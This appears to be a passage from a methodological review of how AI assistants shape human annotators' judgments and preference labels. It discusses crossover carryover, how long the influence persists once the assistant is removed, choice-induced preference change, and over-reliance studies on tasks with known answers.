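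If each interface came first equally often, about four-fifths of the participants used the AI before they worked without it. Chen and colleagues also made the AI's first five suggestions correct so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it. Any standard or trust that participants picked up could have affected their unassisted answers, and the paper reports no analysis of carryover. The true gain from AI might therefore be larger than it appears, though everyone also took the same short course on effective praise, which left participants less to learn from the AI. Using only the first interface each person saw would avoid carryover but leave about 19 people per interface.

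### Why a non-significant test proves little

Researchers often keep the pooled estimate after testing for carryover and finding none. *SmartWalkCoach* (2026), an evaluation of an AI walking companion, includes a term in its model for whether the treatment effect depends on the order of the conditions. It takes a nonsignificant result to indicate that there is no carryover to worry about.

This is weak evidence because such tests rarely have enough data. In the two-order design, the usual estimate of carryover is the period-one difference minus the period-two difference, or 15 − 6 = 9 points in the example. This amounts to comparing annotators' totals over both periods between the two order groups, so the estimate is subject to all the variation between people that the crossover was designed to remove.

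With 100 annotators and the same standard deviation and correlation as before, the margin of error on the carryover is about 14 points. The study would almost certainly detect that the assistant had some effect, but it would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the nine points of carryover. Otherwise, the researchers would report no significant carryover and publish an effect nearly a third too small. They would do better to report the confidence interval, which would run from about −5 to 23 points and so wouldn't rule out carryover.

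A significant result is ambiguous too, since the assistant's effect may have changed over time for some other reason. Ho and Min recommend comparing the two periods as a first check, but warn that biases can offset each other and leave the estimates similar.

Statistical adjustment can't easily replace the missing groups either. Researchers can correct for carryover if all of it works through something they measure at the start of period two, such as tiredness. But here they most need to measure the annotator's new standard of judgment, and the labels are the main evidence of that. Ho and Min show that adjusting for the labels from period one would be a mistake, because those labels reflect both the assistant and the annotator's own tastes, and holding them constant creates a false association between the two.

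Some researchers go further and use the test to decide which data to analyze, keeping both periods if the carryover is not significant and only the first if it is. The problem is that the test and the first-period estimate share the same data. The carryover is most likely to look significant when chance has made the first-period difference unusually large or small, so researchers end up relying on the first period alone in exactly those cases. According to Senn, in *Viewpoint*, Peter Freeman exposed the procedure's flaws in 1989, and researchers were still using it more than 30 years later.

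A labeling study can avoid this by naming the first-period comparison as its main result before collecting data, and by publishing the second-period results for each sequence beside it. Even medical trials rarely do this. Of the 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments that Li and colleagues reviewed, only 16 reported the first period separately, and only 8 mentioned testing for carryover.

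## Does the change last after the assistant is removed?

In the four-sequence example, annotators who had worked with the assistant kept 9 of the 15 points it had added when they labeled new pairs alone. This leftover influence complicates a crossover, but it is also evidence about whether a preference has changed, and researchers can design an experiment to measure it.

### Three labels and a control group

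In a removal design, annotators label some pairs alone, then work with the assistant, then label alone again. A randomly assigned control group labels at the same three times and never gets help. The persistence ratio is the share of the assistant's effect that remains at the end:

$$\text{persistence ratio} = \frac{\text{difference from control after removal}}{\text{difference from control during assistance}} = \frac{59 - 50}{65 - 50} = 0.6$$

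A ratio of 0 means the annotators went back to labeling like the control group, and a ratio of 1 means they kept the whole effect. The ratio can fall below 0 if annotators react against the assistant after it is removed, or exceed 1 if its influence keeps growing.

The ratio is less precise than it looks because both of its parts are uncertain. With 100 annotators in each group, a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5 between the stages, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 when the true ratio is 0.6. If the assistant had little initial effect, the ratio is close to meaningless. Researchers should therefore publish both differences alongside the ratio.

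The first unassisted label makes the estimates more precise and lets researchers check whether the two groups started out alike. It can't replace the control group, because people's labels also change without assistance. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that a gap between groups can shrink because the control group has moved. Suppose that two months later the assisted annotators still choose the firmer answer 59% of the time, but the control group has drifted from 50% to 55%. The ratio drops from 0.6 to about 0.27, although the assisted annotators haven't changed.

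### The same pairs or new ones?

Researchers can retest annotators on the pairs they judged with the assistant or on new pairs. A retest on the smartphone pair shows whether an annotator still chooses B. But someone who chose B with the assistant's help may choose it again from memory or to avoid looking inconsistent. A long gap before the retest weakens both effects but doesn't remove them.

New pairs avoid this problem because the annotator has no earlier choice to repeat. If an annotator reads critiques praising firm advice and later chooses firm answers about mortgages and knee pain, their standard of judgment has probably changed. But new pairs won't detect influence that was specific to the old ones. For example, learning that a medical guideline doesn't exist doesn't help an annotator judge advice about mortgages.

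The new items must also distinguish use of the assistant's standard from cruder habits. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyze an experiment by Federico Cabitza and Lucía Vicente in which medical students practiced a simulated diagnosis with different kinds of AI support. The students later worked alone on 30 cases that depended on a diagnostic criterion they had not been told about. Students who had received feedback after every practice case got 56% right, compared with 46 to 48% for those who had received only advice, with or without the AI's confidence.

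The correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so students would have scored higher whether they had become better at diagnosis or just readier to say "positive". The feedback group also did somewhat worse on the cases with known criteria. A labeling study would have the same ambiguity if the firm answer in every new pair were also the shorter one.

### People who kept an AI's errors

The best-known removal experiments used a simple visual task. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. Participants learned to call a sample positive if most of its cells were one color, say dark, and had to pass a short practice test. The AI's suggestions were right for about five samples in six, but wrong whenever 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

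The first of three experiments involved 169 psychology students. Those who saw the AI's suggestions misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. This experiment did not include a test of whether the effect lasted after the AI was removed.

The second experiment had 199 participants, including a control group that never had help. The assisted group lost the AI after 60 samples, and both groups then judged 25 more. The assisted group misjudged 35% of the 40/60 samples with the AI and 18% without it, while the control group misjudged 6% and 5% in the same two phases. The persistence ratio is therefore (18 − 5)/(35 − 6), or about 0.45. The assisted group's errors increased during the assisted phase, so a ratio based on the end of that phase would be lower.

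Everyone also judged five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had not appeared before. The group that had used the AI put 58% of them in the category that the AI had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, compared with 43% for the control group.

These results are what you would expect if some participants had adopted a new rule. The AI's answers all fit the rule that a sample is positive if at least about 35% of its cells are dark. Someone who picked up that rule would misjudge the 40/60 samples and call the evenly split ones positive. Every image was a new random pattern, so participants couldn't have been repeating remembered answers to particular samples.

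Vicente and Matute also consider whether people had stopped examining the samples closely and needed time to start again. If so, the errors should have faded during the unassisted phase, but they did not fall significantly in the third experiment, where that phase was longer. This is weak evidence because each half of the phase contained only five of the critical samples, but the results for the evenly split samples also favor the explanation that people were following a new rule.

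The averages probably combine people who kept the AI's standard with people who didn't. If everyone in the second experiment had had the same 18% chance of misjudging each of the five critical samples after the AI was removed, the standard deviation across people would have been about 17 points, but it was 31. A ratio of 0.45 may therefore mean that some people kept nearly all of the AI's influence while others kept none.

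The third experiment had 197 participants and used a crossover design. People who started with the AI misjudged 37% of the 40/60 samples with it and 33% afterward. People who started alone misjudged 7%, then 37% once they had the AI. Working alone first gave them no visible protection, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. About 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's recommendations, but this gave no visible protection either.

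This experiment has no group that worked alone throughout. If people working alone would have kept a 7% error rate, as the stable control group in the second experiment suggests, the persistence ratio is about 0.87.

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the second experiment with 86 medical students, 43 of whom had the AI at first. With evenly split samples, 76% of their later answers matched the AI's bias, compared with 39% in the control group. The main results of the three removal experiments are as follows:

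| Experiment | Errors on 40/60 samples during assistance | Errors after removal | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | 35%, against 6% in control | 18%, against 5% | 0.45 |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | 37%, against 7% for people working alone | 33%, against an assumed 7% | 0.87 |
| Vicente and colleagues | 35%, against 1% in control | 26%, against 1% | 0.74 |

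Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that the statistical tests in the 2025 study treated several answers from one student as if they came from different people. This matters for the study's claim that the AI also left students slightly more accurate on other cases, where the error rates were about 0% and 2%, but probably not for the main result. Even if each student got all five critical samples right or all five wrong, which is the worst case, the 25-point difference after the AI was removed would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

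Together, the experiments show that an assistant's influence can outlast its presence within a session. They say less about preferences. The samples had right answers, participants knew the rule, and the AI's labels may have convinced some of them that the rule was subtler than they had been told. That would be learning, even though what they learned was false. (Vicente and Matute have since studied whether warnings prevent it, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.)

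### Biases that appear before the AI answers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used a different method to detect lasting influence. Its experiments tested 1,401 people in total. In one, participants saw a group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but an AI trained on slightly biased human answers called 65% of all the groups sad.

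Participants first judged 150 sets alone. On each of the next 300, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answer, which participants gave before seeing the AI's answer for that set. Among the 50 people in the main condition, the average share of "sad" first answers rose from 50% at baseline to 61% in the last block of trials.

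Another 50 people saw the same AI's answers but believed a human participant had given them. Their bias also grew, though more slowly, from 50.5% "sad" in the first block to 55% in the last. On average, first answers moved 3.9 points from baseline in this group and 6.4 points in the group that knew the answers came from an AI. So deference to AI can explain only part of the effect.

Two more groups saw answers from humans. People who knew this did not become more biased. People who thought the human answers came from an AI changed their own answer in 32% of disagreements, almost exactly as often as people who saw the real AI, but their first answers moved by only 2.5 points. The human answers were less biased, so there was less bias to absorb. Still, the comparison is a reason not to use the rate at which people accept suggestions to predict how much of the influence will last.

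Participants may also be poor judges of how much an assistant has influenced them. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one that overestimated by about 25 points. The biased algorithm raised participants' own estimates by about two points, and the accurate one made their estimates more accurate. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms had equal influence, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

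Participants gave these first answers before they saw the AI's response, so they couldn't have copied it. But the AI was still there and about to respond, so these answers don't show whether the change lasts after it is removed. Someone who expected the AI to answer "sad" might have said "sad" to avoid disagreeing with it.

The third experiment did have a separate stage afterward. Its 100 participants chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, both before and after seeing a set of images. Some saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, and the rest saw abstract patterns. The share of choices going to white men rose from 32% to 38% after the AI images and fell from 28% to 27% after the patterns. Compliance is an unlikely explanation because the AI had not recommended any of the faces. But people may have taken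 the images as evidence about who works in finance, which would again be learning. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these biases last.

### What a choice already reveals

Among annotators who switched to the assistant's side, the share who stay there is a flawed measure of persistence. Chen and Risen identified the flaw while studying whether choosing something makes people like it more.

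In the standard experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank several items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists took this "spreading" as a sign that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that the ratings would spread apart even if no preference changed. Ratings are imperfect measures, so a person may not equally like two items they rated equally. Their choice is further evidence of which item they already liked more, and their later ratings tend to reflect the same preference.

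Their simplest example comes from an experiment with four-year-olds by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom. The children chose between two things they had rated equally, then between the one they had rejected and a third with the same rating. They picked the rejected item only 37% of the time, which seemed to show that rejecting it had made them like it less, but a similar result would be expected even if their preferences never changed. Suppose a child chooses item A over item B, and the third item is C. Three of the six possible orders of preference are consistent with that choice: ABC, ACB and CAB. The child prefers C to B in two of those three, so they should pick B only about a third of the time.

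Chen and Risen tested their argument by having some people choose only after they had ranked a set of art prints twice. In a study of 80 people, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places when the choice came between the rankings. They moved apart by 1.75 places when the choice came after both rankings and so couldn't have caused the change. In a second study of 100 people, who knew they would receive the print they chose, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94, a difference that was not quite significant.

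The same problem would affect a retest of labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 annotators, 80% prefer B, everyone makes mistakes 10% of the time, and 90 of the 260 who first choose A switch to B without any help. Suppose an assistant recommends B between the two passes and everyone ignores it. When the 90 switchers label the pair a third time, about 67, or 74%, choose B again, because most of them preferred B from the start. A researcher who followed only these people would conclude that the assistant had persuaded all 90 and that the change had lasted in about three-quarters of them.

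Randomizing which response the assistant favors avoids the error. Half the annotators read a critique favoring A and half read one favoring B, and the researcher compares the later unassisted labels of everyone in each half. In this example, 74% of each half choose B, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. If the critiques had a lasting influence, the two halves would differ. The persistence ratio is the later difference between the halves divided by the difference during assistance.

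The analysis has to include the annotators who rejected the critique. If the researcher kept only those who agreed with it, 88% of the annotators who agreed with the critique favoring B would choose B later, compared with 35% of those who agreed with the critique favoring A. The assistant would appear to have a large and lasting effect even though it had none.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although it can be recovered in a particular case. *When Flexibility Is Stable* cites work by Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski showing that the artifact matters less the more random people's choices are. But in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people whose preferences never changed, and the ratings still spread apart after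 difficult choices.

Choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat. Izuma and Murayama combined four estimates that properly addressed the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of conventional studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 artifact-free studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40.

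Choice blindness provides similar evidence. Johansson et al. (2013) let people believe they had chosen faces they had actually rejected. When the same pairs came up again, people chose those faces more often and rated them as more attractive.

Complying with the assistant could itself construct a preference. An annotator might pick B only because the assistant recommended it, then come to prefer B because they remember picking it. To test this, researchers could show some annotators the assistant's critique without asking them for a label. If only the annotators who had recorded a choice later preferred B, the act of choosing would have caused the preference.

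### Reading a change that fades or lasts

The four explanations lead to different expectations, but they overlap more than you might hope:

| Explanation | Same pair, after removal | New pairs, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The label returns to the annotator's own preference, unless they repeat the earlier answer | The effect disappears |
| Revelation | The new label lasts | The effect lasts if the annotator now notices the same features without help |
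| Learning | The new label lasts as long as the belief does | The effect lasts if the fact or rule applies to other pairs |
| Construction | The new label may last or fade | The effect lasts if the annotator has adopted a general standard |

The clearest result would be annotators returning to their original choice on the same pair as soon as the assistant is removed. This would suggest that they had been complying with the assistant, since annotators who had learned a fact or recognized their own preference would have little reason to switch back. It wouldn't prove compliance, because a constructed preference can also be short-lived.

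Fading on new pairs is weaker evidence that annotators were only deferring to the assistant. Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutoring in high-school mathematics, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed the results from 44 classrooms. One version of the tutor raised scores on assisted practice by 36 percentage points. On an exam taken without the tutor minutes later, those students scored 0.4 points lower than the control group (confidence interval about −4 to +3). The persistence ratio was therefore close to zero, but this is better explained by the loss of a useful tool than by deference to the tutor. An annotator who relies on critiques to spot a pushy tone may likewise stop spotting it when the critiques stop, even if each critique had revealed a preference the annotator really held.

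If a change lasts, particularly on new pairs, compliance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a persistence ratio of 0.6, for example, would fit revelation, learning and construction equally well. The annotator who keeps choosing firm answers may have discovered that they had long respected plain speaking, learned that vague advice leads to worse decisions, or absorbed the assistant's taste.

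If annotators hold a preference for months, apply it to new cases and defend it, a developer could reasonably argue that it is now their own and should be respected, however they acquired it. But their labels still aren't independent evidence that the assistant was right, because an assistant with the opposite standard might have produced an equally durable preference in the other direction. Repeating the removal test with an assistant that favors the opposite side would show whether this happens.

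### Weeks and years later

Most of these experiments retested people within minutes, on perceptual judgments. Retesting opinions after weeks would better address the question about feedback. In the social media experiment described earlier, Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions, but only in the same sitting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the persistence of over-reliance on automated outputs appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a ratio measured on cell images is a poor guide to opinions.

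The closest study is an experiment by Corbett and Tangen, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyze. The 375 participants strongly believed a misconception about psychology. Some discussed it with an AI that tried to correct it, some read a textbook refutation, and some had a neutral conversation with an AI. Corbett and Tangen measured the belief beforehand, immediately afterward, after 10 days and after two months.

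At first, the corrective conversation reduced belief in the misconception more than the textbook did. After two months, both corrections were still more effective than the neutral conversation. An AI's arguments can therefore affect beliefs for weeks. But these beliefs were factual errors, and the AI gave reasons to abandon them, so the obvious explanation is that people learned. A comparable study of feedback would use questions on which informed people disagree, such as how firmly a chatbot should advise a parent.

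Long intervals also make the comparison harder to maintain because participants drop out. Of the 375 participants, 311 completed every stage. If people who resented being corrected were more likely to leave, the effect would look more durable than it was.

The longest follow-up concerns choices made without AI. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Tali Sharot and colleagues had people rate vacation destinations, choose hypothetically between them, and rate them again both immediately afterward and two and a half to three years later. They report that the choices had changed preferences at both times. The study used 39 undergraduates and 80 destinations, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*.

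Izuma and Murayama doubt the long-term result. Sharot and colleagues corrected for what a choice reveals by comparing destinations that people chose between at the start with others that they chose between only at the end, about three years later. Choices made so far apart may not be equally noisy, which would make the correction wrong. Sharot and colleagues also did not report a significant difference between the two sets of destinations at the final session. A labeling study could avoid the problem of unequal noise by randomizing which answer the assistant favored at the start, because that assignment would still be random three years later.

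## What do tasks with known answers add?

Suppose an annotator still prefers firm advice two months after losing the assistant. The labels don't show whether the assistant improved their judgment or distorted it, because there is no agreed answer to compare them with. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, such as whether a sentence is accurate or an X-ray shows disease. They can then compare what people do when the assistant is right with what they do when it is wrong.

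### Four outcomes

| | Assistant is right | Assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's final answer agrees with it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Annotator's final answer differs | Unwarranted skepticism | Appropriate skepticism |

If the assistant is always right, an annotator who copies every suggestion scores as well as one who checks them all, so some suggestions have to be wrong by design. With only 15 wrong suggestions, the margin of error on one annotator's rate of accepting them is about 25 percentage points. But if half the suggestions are wrong, annotators may notice and stop trusting any of them.

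Agreeing with a wrong suggestion doesn't mean that the assistant caused the mistake. Suppose an annotator working alone answers a fraction *a* of two-option questions correctly. With the assistant, they copy it on a fraction *f* of questions and ignore it on the rest. Then

$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right}) = f + (1-f)a, \qquad P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong}) = f + (1-f)(1-a)$$

If *a* is 0.75 and *f* is 0.2, the annotator agrees with 80% of the right suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones. Without help, they would have picked the wrong answer on 25% of the questions where the suggestion was wrong. To measure the harm, researchers need either an unassisted group or a first answer from each annotator before the suggestion appears. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, assesses whether people relied on the AI appropriately using only cases where their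 first answer disagreed with it.

### Do people follow good advice more than bad?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recorded first answers from 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In one condition, a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time, and participants could question it. These are the shares of the 448 sessions that ended with the correct answer:

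| | Participant was right at first | Participant was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 90% | 75% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 49% | 19% |

When participants disagreed with the adviser, they switched to its answer 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. So they could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but a wrong adviser still persuaded them to abandon about half of their correct answers. The 24-point difference may also overstate this ability, because people who start out wrong may be less sure of themselves and so easier to persuade, whatever the argument.

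Overall accuracy barely changed, from 61% to 60%, but this result depends heavily on how often the adviser was right. If participants had switched at the same rates with an adviser that was right about 90% of the claims, their final accuracy would have been about 79%, although they might have trusted a better adviser more. The separate switching rates are therefore more useful than overall accuracy.

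In another condition, two AIs debated each claim, and accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. People with mainstream views changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asking 507 people questions about little-known science and technology. About half the participants in each condition began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate about the question, and fell from 51% to 49% among people with a single adviser.

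Some of the 16-point gain from debate could be noise, because random changes of mind on a two-option question pull accuracy toward 50%, and the debate group started below that. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would give the final accuracy a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly above chance. No group answered twice without reading any arguments, which would have shown how much of the gain was noise.

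The form of help matters too. The raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident, and it was right about only 60% of them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% |
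| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Evidence improved raters' accuracy where the AI was right without reducing it where the AI was wrong, as you would expect if raters were learning from the evidence. The reasoning and verdicts moved raters toward the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, which fits compliance, although a rater could also have sincerely believed a bad argument. These results may not last. When the researchers tested the same pool of raters again after they had practiced, the evidence no longer helped, and help that included the AI's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate overall.

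### Fifty knee X-rays

Baltay and colleagues measured all four outcomes in a crossover study. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier and once without, with a 28-day washout in between. The images came from a public repository that had already labeled them. The researchers chose images so that the classifier contradicted the repository's label on 15 of the 50, missing eight cases and raising seven false alarms.

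In the assisted session, students marked the features they could see, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence. They then saw the classifier's answer, with a confidence score and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. After seeing these, they could change their diagnosis.

By the repository's labels, students were right 60.4% of the time without the AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. Their first answers in the assisted session were also right 60.4% of the time, so the improvement came after they saw the classifier's answer. After seeing it, they changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones. Comparing answers before and after within a single session also avoids most concerns about carryover in a crossover.

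Students agreed with a wrong classifier in 15.6% of their final decisions, or about 400 of 2,550. But they abandoned a correct first answer only 59 times, so in at least 85% of these cases of "over-reliance", they had already made the mistake before seeing the AI's answer. The classifier may still have discouraged them from reconsidering.

Baltay and colleagues then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the images without seeing the repository's labels or the classifier's answers. After discussing their disagreements, the panel graded 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate, between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, students were right 78.4% of the time without the AI and 80.8% with it. This gain was not significant in the main analysis.

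| Outcome | Repository labels, 50 images | Panel's grades, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | 50.9% | 66.4% |
| Over-reliance | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Appropriate skepticism | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Unwarranted skepticism | 19.1% | 11.4% |

Measured over-reliance fell by half, although the students' decisions were the same in both analyses. Slightly more than half of that drop came from leaving out the indeterminate images, and the rest from using the panel's grades on the remaining images. The personality trait most strongly associated with accuracy also changed with the reference standard, from extraversion to neuroticism.

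The AI may still have helped a little on the 27 clear images. Two secondary tests found a small but statistically significant gain, and the main analysis was compatible with anything from a slight loss to a moderate benefit. But a student who called all 27 diseased would have been right 77.8% of the time, so the high scores are not very informative.

### A gain where there was no clear answer

Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 indeterminate images. According to the repository's labels, the classifier's answer corrected 116 mistakes on these images and introduced 26, so they account for 90 of the net gain of 125 correct answers across the whole set. When Baltay and colleagues counted all 23 images as healthy, or all 23 as diseased, the overall benefit of assistance was no longer significant.

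The classifier was trained on other images with labels from the same repository, and it agreed with the repository on 15 of these 23. A student who switched to the classifier's answer would therefore usually move toward the repository's label and appear to improve, even though the panel thought the image had no clear answer. The student may have learned only how the repository's labelers tended to classify borderline images.

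A developer could make the same mistake with preference labels. Suppose earlier annotators mostly chose firm answers, and an assistant trained on their labels persuades new annotators to do the same on close calls. If the developer uses the earlier labels as the answer key, the new annotators will seem to have become more accurate, when they may only have adopted the earlier annotators' taste.

The panel isn't a perfect reference standard either. Before discussing the images, its members agreed with a kappa of only 0.18 on the full five-grade scale and 0.38 on whether an image was healthy or diseased. They also graded the images as more severe on average than the repository did, which could reflect different grading habits rather than errors in the repository. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude that the benefit depends on which expert standard they use, and don't claim that the panel's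 is correct. On the 27 clear images, there was also a small, nonsignificant gain with the repository's labels, so the choice of images mattered more than the relabeling.

### When the assistant and the answer key share mistakes

Errors in an answer key can make an assistant look better or worse, depending on whether the assistant makes the same ones. Suppose an annotator is right on 80 of 100 two-option items, an assistant is right on 90, and the key is wrong on 10. If the annotator copies the assistant on every item, their true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Their score against the key, however, is 100% if the assistant and the key are wrong on the same 10 items, and 80% if their errors don't overlap.

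| Items the answer key gets wrong | Measured accuracy alone | Measured accuracy with assistant | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| The same 10 as the assistant | 74% | 100% | 26 points |
| A different 10 | 74% | 80% | 6 points |

If the assistant makes exactly the same errors as the answer key, an annotator who copies the assistant gets a perfect score, and one who correctly rejects its mistakes loses points. This case is extreme, but errors can overlap whenever developers train an assistant on labels from the same source as the key. They certainly can when the same model influenced the labels in the key, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* advises against using such labels as a key. Researchers can reduce the risk by writing the answers before choosing the assistant, or by having experts who have never seen its suggestions check the key.

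### Giving people the preference

Questions of taste have no known correct answer, but an experimenter can create one by assigning participants a preference. For example, annotators could judge the smartphone answers on behalf of an imaginary parent who cares twice as much about whether the sources are real as about being left to make their own decision. Answer A cites a guideline that doesn't exist, so B is correct, even for an annotator who would personally choose A. Researchers can then have the assistant argue for A and count how often annotators abandon the assigned preference.

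This design gives participants a finished preference and measures how accurately they express it and how often they comply with an assistant that contradicts it. It is a poor test of construction because the assistant has little left to construct.

The driving experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that the assigned rule has to specify how to compare drives, as well as the point values. Participants who had learned the same point values could still label a pair of drives differently, depending on whether they added up the points or judged the quality of the decisions.

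The researchers tried to move people toward one rule or the other. In one experiment, they displayed the relevant total for each drive without telling participants to use it. In another, they taught participants to calculate the total and gave them feedback on practice pairs. They also tested whether trained participants applied the rule to a new game with a spaceship and different point values. The lightest intervention changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or better decision-making.

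The table gives the percentage of labels that agreed with each target rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per condition | Adding up points | Judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the totals | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
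| Rewording the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In a follow-up experiment with random teleportation and 10 people per condition, rewording the question had no significant effect on agreement with the intended rule. The statistical tests use the label, not the person, as the unit of analysis, so most of the positive results rest on hundreds of labels from nine or ten people per condition. The displayed totals are the strongest evidence.

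People also followed a rule they only partly agreed with. Participants rated their agreement with the rule they were taught from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for those trained to add up points and 6.3 for those trained to judge decisions. In both groups, about 75% of labels followed the taught rule. In the new game, labels followed the points rule more often than the decisions rule (86% compared with 73%), although participants agreed with it less. So an annotator can learn to label consistently by a standard they don't endorse.

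The training experiment is a less natural test of preferences than the others because the researchers also changed the final question. People in the points condition had to say which path had the highest "score so far", even if they preferred the other path.

A researcher who treated adding up points as the only correct rule would have reported that training raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. Someone who started from the other rule might have said that the training taught people to ignore good decisions. Higher agreement with the target rule also didn't guarantee that a system trained on the labels would be better. Labels from people trained to add up points produced comparatively poor reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in learning from that kind of label.

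### Beliefs about what the AI can do

An assigned rule can also be incomplete because the best label may depend on how well the AI will perform after training. For example, a labeler who wants a car to arrive quickly and intact might prefer a short road along a cliff if the AI will be an expert driver, and a longer, safer road if it will be a clumsy one.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs about the AI's abilities affect labels. They randomly assigned participants to watch a simulated car drive well, watch it drift across lanes and crash, or see no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives. In each pair, one drive was faster and the other more cautious.

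People who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who had seen the crash favored caution more would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that they favored it less. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

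The researchers collected data from 259 people but analyzed only 138 (46 in each group), mainly because many failed the attention checks. They also used only answers given with extremely high confidence. If the crash video made people less sure about the faster drives, this filter could have changed which choices remained in each group. The result is therefore evidence that beliefs can affect labels, but not a good estimate of how much they do.

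This experiment had no assigned scoring rule that determined the correct choice, so it can't show which group labeled better. Dandekar and colleagues addressed that question with simulated labelers in a small grid world. The trained agent usually performed best when the labelers' assumption about its error rate was close to the truth.

The videos probably caused people to learn something, or at least changed their beliefs, since they gave people no obvious reason to care less about speed. An assistant's remarks about a model's abilities could change labels in the same way. So an experiment that assigns preferences should tell participants what to assume about the AI as well as what to value.

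### Can results on facts be applied to contested questions?

Findings from tasks with known answers may generalize to matters of taste because much of the situation stays the same. An annotator who is tired, paid by the item and faced with a confident critique has similar reasons to defer to it whether the question is about medicine or tone. If people abandon correct answers that they could check, they probably sometimes defer on matters of taste too. On this view, deference on factual tasks gives a rough minimum for deference on contested ones.

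One objection is that people may defer more when they can't check anything, and *Bias in the Loop* provides some support for this. Its 2,784 annotators reviewed suggested emissions figures from company reports, some with errors that the researchers had planted. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the annotation rules. However, the study had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell whether some annotators would have misapplied the rules anyway.

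The X-ray study found a similar pattern. After seeing the classifier's answer, students changed 12% of their answers on the indeterminate images and 7% on the clear ones. They may have deferred more on the indeterminate images, or they may have disagreed with the classifier more often on those images.

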